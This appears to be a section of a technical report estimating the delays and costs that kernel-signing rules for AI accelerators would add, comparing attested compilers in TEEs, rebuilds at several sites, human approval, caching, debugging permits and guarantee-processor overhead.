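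*Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) studied an older version of vLLM on an H100. Producing and storing the compiled graphs took 11 to 21 seconds, depending on the model, and loading them from a cache took 3 to 6 seconds. Using a less powerful GPU, the L40S, hardly changed the start-up time, because most of the work ran on the CPU. This fits the earlier sketch of a trusted compiler, which needed a GPU only to time candidates.

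### The price of each extra step

**Checking a signature** should take very little time. Arko and Asad don't publish timings for Kettle, but its checks involve only one signature and a few hashes. An ordinary processor core can verify thousands of signatures and hash hundreds of megabytes per second. Suppose a guarantee processor is much slower and manages 100 signatures and 50 MB per second. It would hash Qwen's 34 MB in 0.7 seconds. If the files contained 73 kernels, as NanoGPT's do, verifying their signatures would take another 0.7 seconds. Kim and colleagues found that vLLM already takes longer than this, 2.9 seconds, to compute the keys that identify the installed compiler, partly because it reads Triton's entire 396 MiB library on every start.

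**Compiling inside a TEE** has a larger overhead, which depends on how the builder sets it up. Hugenroth and colleagues built nine small programs, the Clang compiler and the Linux kernel one after another:

| Where the build ran | All builds | Clang alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server, in a container | 1 h 22 min | 54 min |
| TEE, in a container | 1 h 34 min (+14%) | 63 min |
| TEE, with the gVisor sandbox | 2 h 14 min (+62%) | 79 min |

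These totals exclude the average of 42.1 seconds it took to start each TEE. Some small programs compiled faster inside the TEE, probably because it keeps all its files in memory. The text editor Neovim took 167 seconds to compile in the TEE, compared with 185 outside it, but 312 with gVisor.

A service that keeps TEEs running in advance can avoid the start-up delay. One TEE could handle many kernel requests, as in the earlier sketch of a trusted compiler. Kettle starts a new virtual machine for every build, which isolates builds better, but the start-up delay would be a nuisance for a kernel that compiles in 2 seconds. There seem to be no published timings of Triton or torch.compile in a TEE, so the 14% is only a rough guide.

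**Sending work to a shared compiler** adds a short network delay and possibly a long queue. Suppose that requests arrive at random and take 60 seconds on average, with the usual textbook assumptions about how much they vary. If a single compiler is busy a fraction *ρ* of the time, the average wait before a request starts is

60 seconds × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

The wait is 60 seconds when the compiler is busy 50% of the time and 240 seconds, four times as long as the compilation, when it is busy 80% of the time. Ten compilers sharing one queue, each busy 80% of the time, would reduce the wait to about 12 seconds. An authority could keep queues short by paying for spare capacity, though a rush before a conference deadline might still overwhelm that capacity.

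Kim and colleagues' system already avoids some of this work. When several servers need the same compiled code, the first one compiles it and the others wait. If anything goes wrong, a server compiles the code itself. Strict signing rules out that fallback, so an outage at the shared compiler would stop every job that needed a new kernel.

**Rebuilding at several sites** needs more computing because, as Ron and Monperrus point out, each site does roughly as much work as the first. It needn't take much longer if the sites compile at the same time, but with autotuning the second site can't compile the winning version until the first has found it. In Meta's job, everything except timing the candidates took 1,588 seconds, so a second site that started only after the first had finished could add up to that much again.

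The outputs might also differ for trivial reasons. Kim and colleagues had two servers compile three models independently. The compiled files had the same names and differed only in a few bytes that recorded timing measurements. The complete files would not have matched, so the builders would have to remove those bytes or leave them out of the hash.

**Approval by people** adds the delay that is hardest to estimate, because there seem to be no published measurements of how long people take to approve a kernel. If each review takes 10 minutes, as assumed earlier, one reviewer could keep up with two researchers who each submit 20 kernels a day. Most of the delay would come from queues, questions, weekends and time zones.

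### A researcher who tries 20 changes a day

Suppose that a researcher works eight hours a day and tries 20 changes to a model, each of which needs new machine code. The example also assumes:

- Compilation takes 60 seconds on the researcher's own server.
- A TEE adds 14% to that, or 62% with gVisor, and takes 42.1 seconds to start if it isn't already running.
- Two rebuilding sites need 5 seconds to exchange and compare hashes.
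- Human reviewers answer one working day after each request.
- Each change depends on the result of the previous one, so the researcher can't submit them all at once.

| Scheme | Wait per change | Wait for 20 changes | Added by the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local just-in-time compilation | 60 s | 20 min | None |
| Attested compiler, already running | 68 s | 23 min | 3 min |
| Attested compiler with gVisor, already running | 97 s | 32 min | 12 min |
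| Attested compiler, new TEE each time | 111 s | 37 min | 17 min |
| Two rebuilds at the same time | 65 s | 22 min | 2 min |
| Two rebuilds, one after the other | 125 s | 42 min | 22 min |
| Human approval | 1 working day | 20 working days | About four weeks |

When an attested compiler is already running, most of the wait is ordinary compilation. Starting a new TEE each time adds more delay than the slower compilation inside it. When a human must approve the kernel, approval takes so much longer than compilation that a faster compiler would make no noticeable difference.

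Compiler speed matters even more for a large model. At 500 seconds per compilation, compiling 20 changes a day would take 2 hours and 47 minutes under the local scheme. An attested compiler would add 70 seconds to each compilation, or about 23 minutes a day. Meta's engineers saved around 2,500 seconds per compilation, so improvements like theirs could easily outweigh the overhead of a TEE.

The result for human approval depends heavily on the assumption that changes depend on each other. A researcher who could plan all 20 changes in advance would submit them today and have all the answers tomorrow. Large laboratories might therefore run more experiments in parallel, which would use more accelerators to learn the same amount. Debugging and kernel tuning usually can't be done this way.

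### What caching changes

Not every change needs a new kernel. Changing the training data doesn't usually require one, and neither does a new learning rate if the program keeps it in a tensor. If a share *h* of changes can use kernels that already have signatures, the average wait is

*h* × *w* + (1 − *h*) × (*c* + *d*)

where *w* is the time to load saved kernels, *c* is the compilation time and *d* is the delay that the scheme adds. Suppose that *w* is 10 seconds and half the changes can reuse kernels. The average wait falls to 35 seconds with local compilation and 39 with an attested compiler that is already running. With human approval it is still about 4 working hours, so the 20 changes take 10 days instead of 20.

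With human approval, about 96% of changes would have to reuse signed kernels to bring the average below 20 minutes. Serving a finished model could probably achieve that, but research on new kernels couldn't. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a cache that stored test results for kernels an AI model wrote during training. Over three weeks, only about 16% of the kernels matched an earlier one, even though the comparison ignored comments and formatting. Those matches still saved 227.6 hours of testing. With a 16% match rate, about 17 of the 20 changes would need a new signature.

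An AI agent can also try far more than 20 changes a day. In *AutoKernel*, each attempt takes about 90 seconds: 30 to check the results, 30 to measure the speed and 30 for the agent to think and edit the code. That makes 40 attempts an hour, or 300 to 400 in a ten-hour run. Triton compiles a kernel in 1 to 5 seconds, so a TEE that slowed compilation by 14% would add less than a second to each attempt. Starting a new TEE for each attempt would reduce the rate to about 27 an hour. If each attempt needed a day for human approval, the same run would take 300 to 400 days.

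### Tolerable cost and tolerable delay

Petrie and Aarne's rough limits for the extra cost of flexHEG were 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% under regulations and 20% with high-level political support. In the example, an attested compiler that was already running would take up 3 minutes of an eight-hour day, or 0.6%. Starting a new TEE each time would take up 3.5%, and two rebuilds in sequence would take up 4.5%. If lost time cost as much as any other working time, all three would fall within the 5% limit, and the compiler that was already running would also meet the 1–2% limit.

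But the limits concern cost, which can be a poor measure of delay. Hugenroth and colleagues did most of their builds on a rented server that cost $0.34 an hour. At that price, the second site in the example would spend about 11 cents a day on 20 minutes of compiling, but the researcher could lose 22 minutes waiting for it.

The difference is much greater for human approval. Suppose a project spends $10,000 a day on accelerators, and a reviewer who costs $100 an hour takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to review its 20 kernels. The review costs $333, or 3.3% of one day's accelerator budget. If the project can lend its accelerators to other teams while it waits, the scheme meets the 5% limit even though a day's work takes four weeks.

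Petrie and Aarne aim for minimal impact on development and debugging but don't quantify it, so a signing rule would need to set its own limits on delay. For example, an authority might promise to sign 95% of research kernels within 10 seconds and to have a person answer urgent requests within an hour.

### Debugging needs unsigned code

Delays hurt most during debugging. To find a fault in a kernel, a programmer might add a check on a memory address, save an intermediate value or turn off an optimization. Each step changes the machine code, and the programmer throws most versions away within minutes. Asking reviewers to check them would waste their time too.

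Even without signatures, large programs are slow to debug. *Kerncap* (Ramos and Lowery, 2026) reports that on AMD hardware, llama.cpp, a program for running language models, took 128 seconds to rebuild after an edit and 8.3 seconds to run. The paper's tool extracts a single kernel from a running program, along with its inputs and the contents of the GPU's memory, so that a developer can change and rerun it separately. This made the cycle of editing, compiling and checking 13.6 times faster.

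Under a signing rule, an operator could use a similar tool to capture a faulty kernel on the production cluster, then debug it on a small research cluster that accepts unsigned code. Only the final fix would need a signature, though the capture tool would also need approval because it sits between the program and AMD's runtime software.

Ramos and Lowery's captures ranged from 152 MB to 30 GB and included part of a model's weights, which a laboratory might not want to move to a less secure cluster. Their tool reruns one kernel at a time, so it wouldn't reproduce a fault that appears only when thousands of accelerators exchange data.

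The copy must also keep the original tuning settings, because a numerical fault might disappear if the research cluster tuned the kernel again. In a test of an attention kernel with 16-bit numbers, switching from the fastest setting to the second fastest slightly changed 11.3% of the output values and made the kernel 7.7% slower.

For faults that occur only at full scale, the authority could issue a temporary permit. It might let certain accelerators load unsigned kernels for a few hours, while their guarantee processors logged everything and blocked any export of weights. The permit would be an obvious target for abuse, so the authority would have to limit how often an operator could use one.

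Without such a permit, the delay could also cost money. If a 90-day training run had to stop for a day while reviewers considered a fix, and its accelerators sat idle, the run would cost about 1.1% more. Five such stops would add 5.6%, which is over the limit for a regulatory burden.

### The guarantee processor's own delay

The estimates so far assume that a signed kernel runs as fast as an unsigned one. That may not be true if a guarantee processor handles all the traffic in and out of the accelerator. As Ansari noted, there is still no published figure for any slowdown this causes.

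Petrie and Aarne do estimate the work needed to encrypt an H100's traffic, as a share of the chip's computing power:

| Traffic | Data per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, the connection to the host and the wider network | 128 GB | About 0.5% |
| NVLink, the direct connection to other GPUs | 900 GB | About 3% |
| The accelerator's own memory | 3,000 GB | About 11% |

These figures measure how much processing encryption needs, not how much it would slow a job down. Dedicated circuits could do this processing, most of it before the data arrives, so the added delay might be close to zero. However, Petrie and Aarne note that the H100's built-in encryption of PCIe traffic adds latency.

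An admission check for kernels might not need to inspect all of this traffic closely. New kernels normally arrive from the host over PCIe, the slowest of the three connections. The guarantee processor could check kernels there and inspect ordinary data less closely, provided the chip could not run code from unchecked memory.

Small delays could still matter if they affected every launch. The measurements of Llama-3-8B in an earlier section imply about 60,000 kernel launches per second while the model generates text for one user. If the guarantee processor added one microsecond to each launch, with no overlap with other work, generation would take about 6% longer. Reading a prompt would take only about 0.3% longer, because the model launches fewer and larger kernels. A prototype would therefore need separate tests for generation, prompt reading, and training across many accelerators, where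 network delays could matter more than launch delays.
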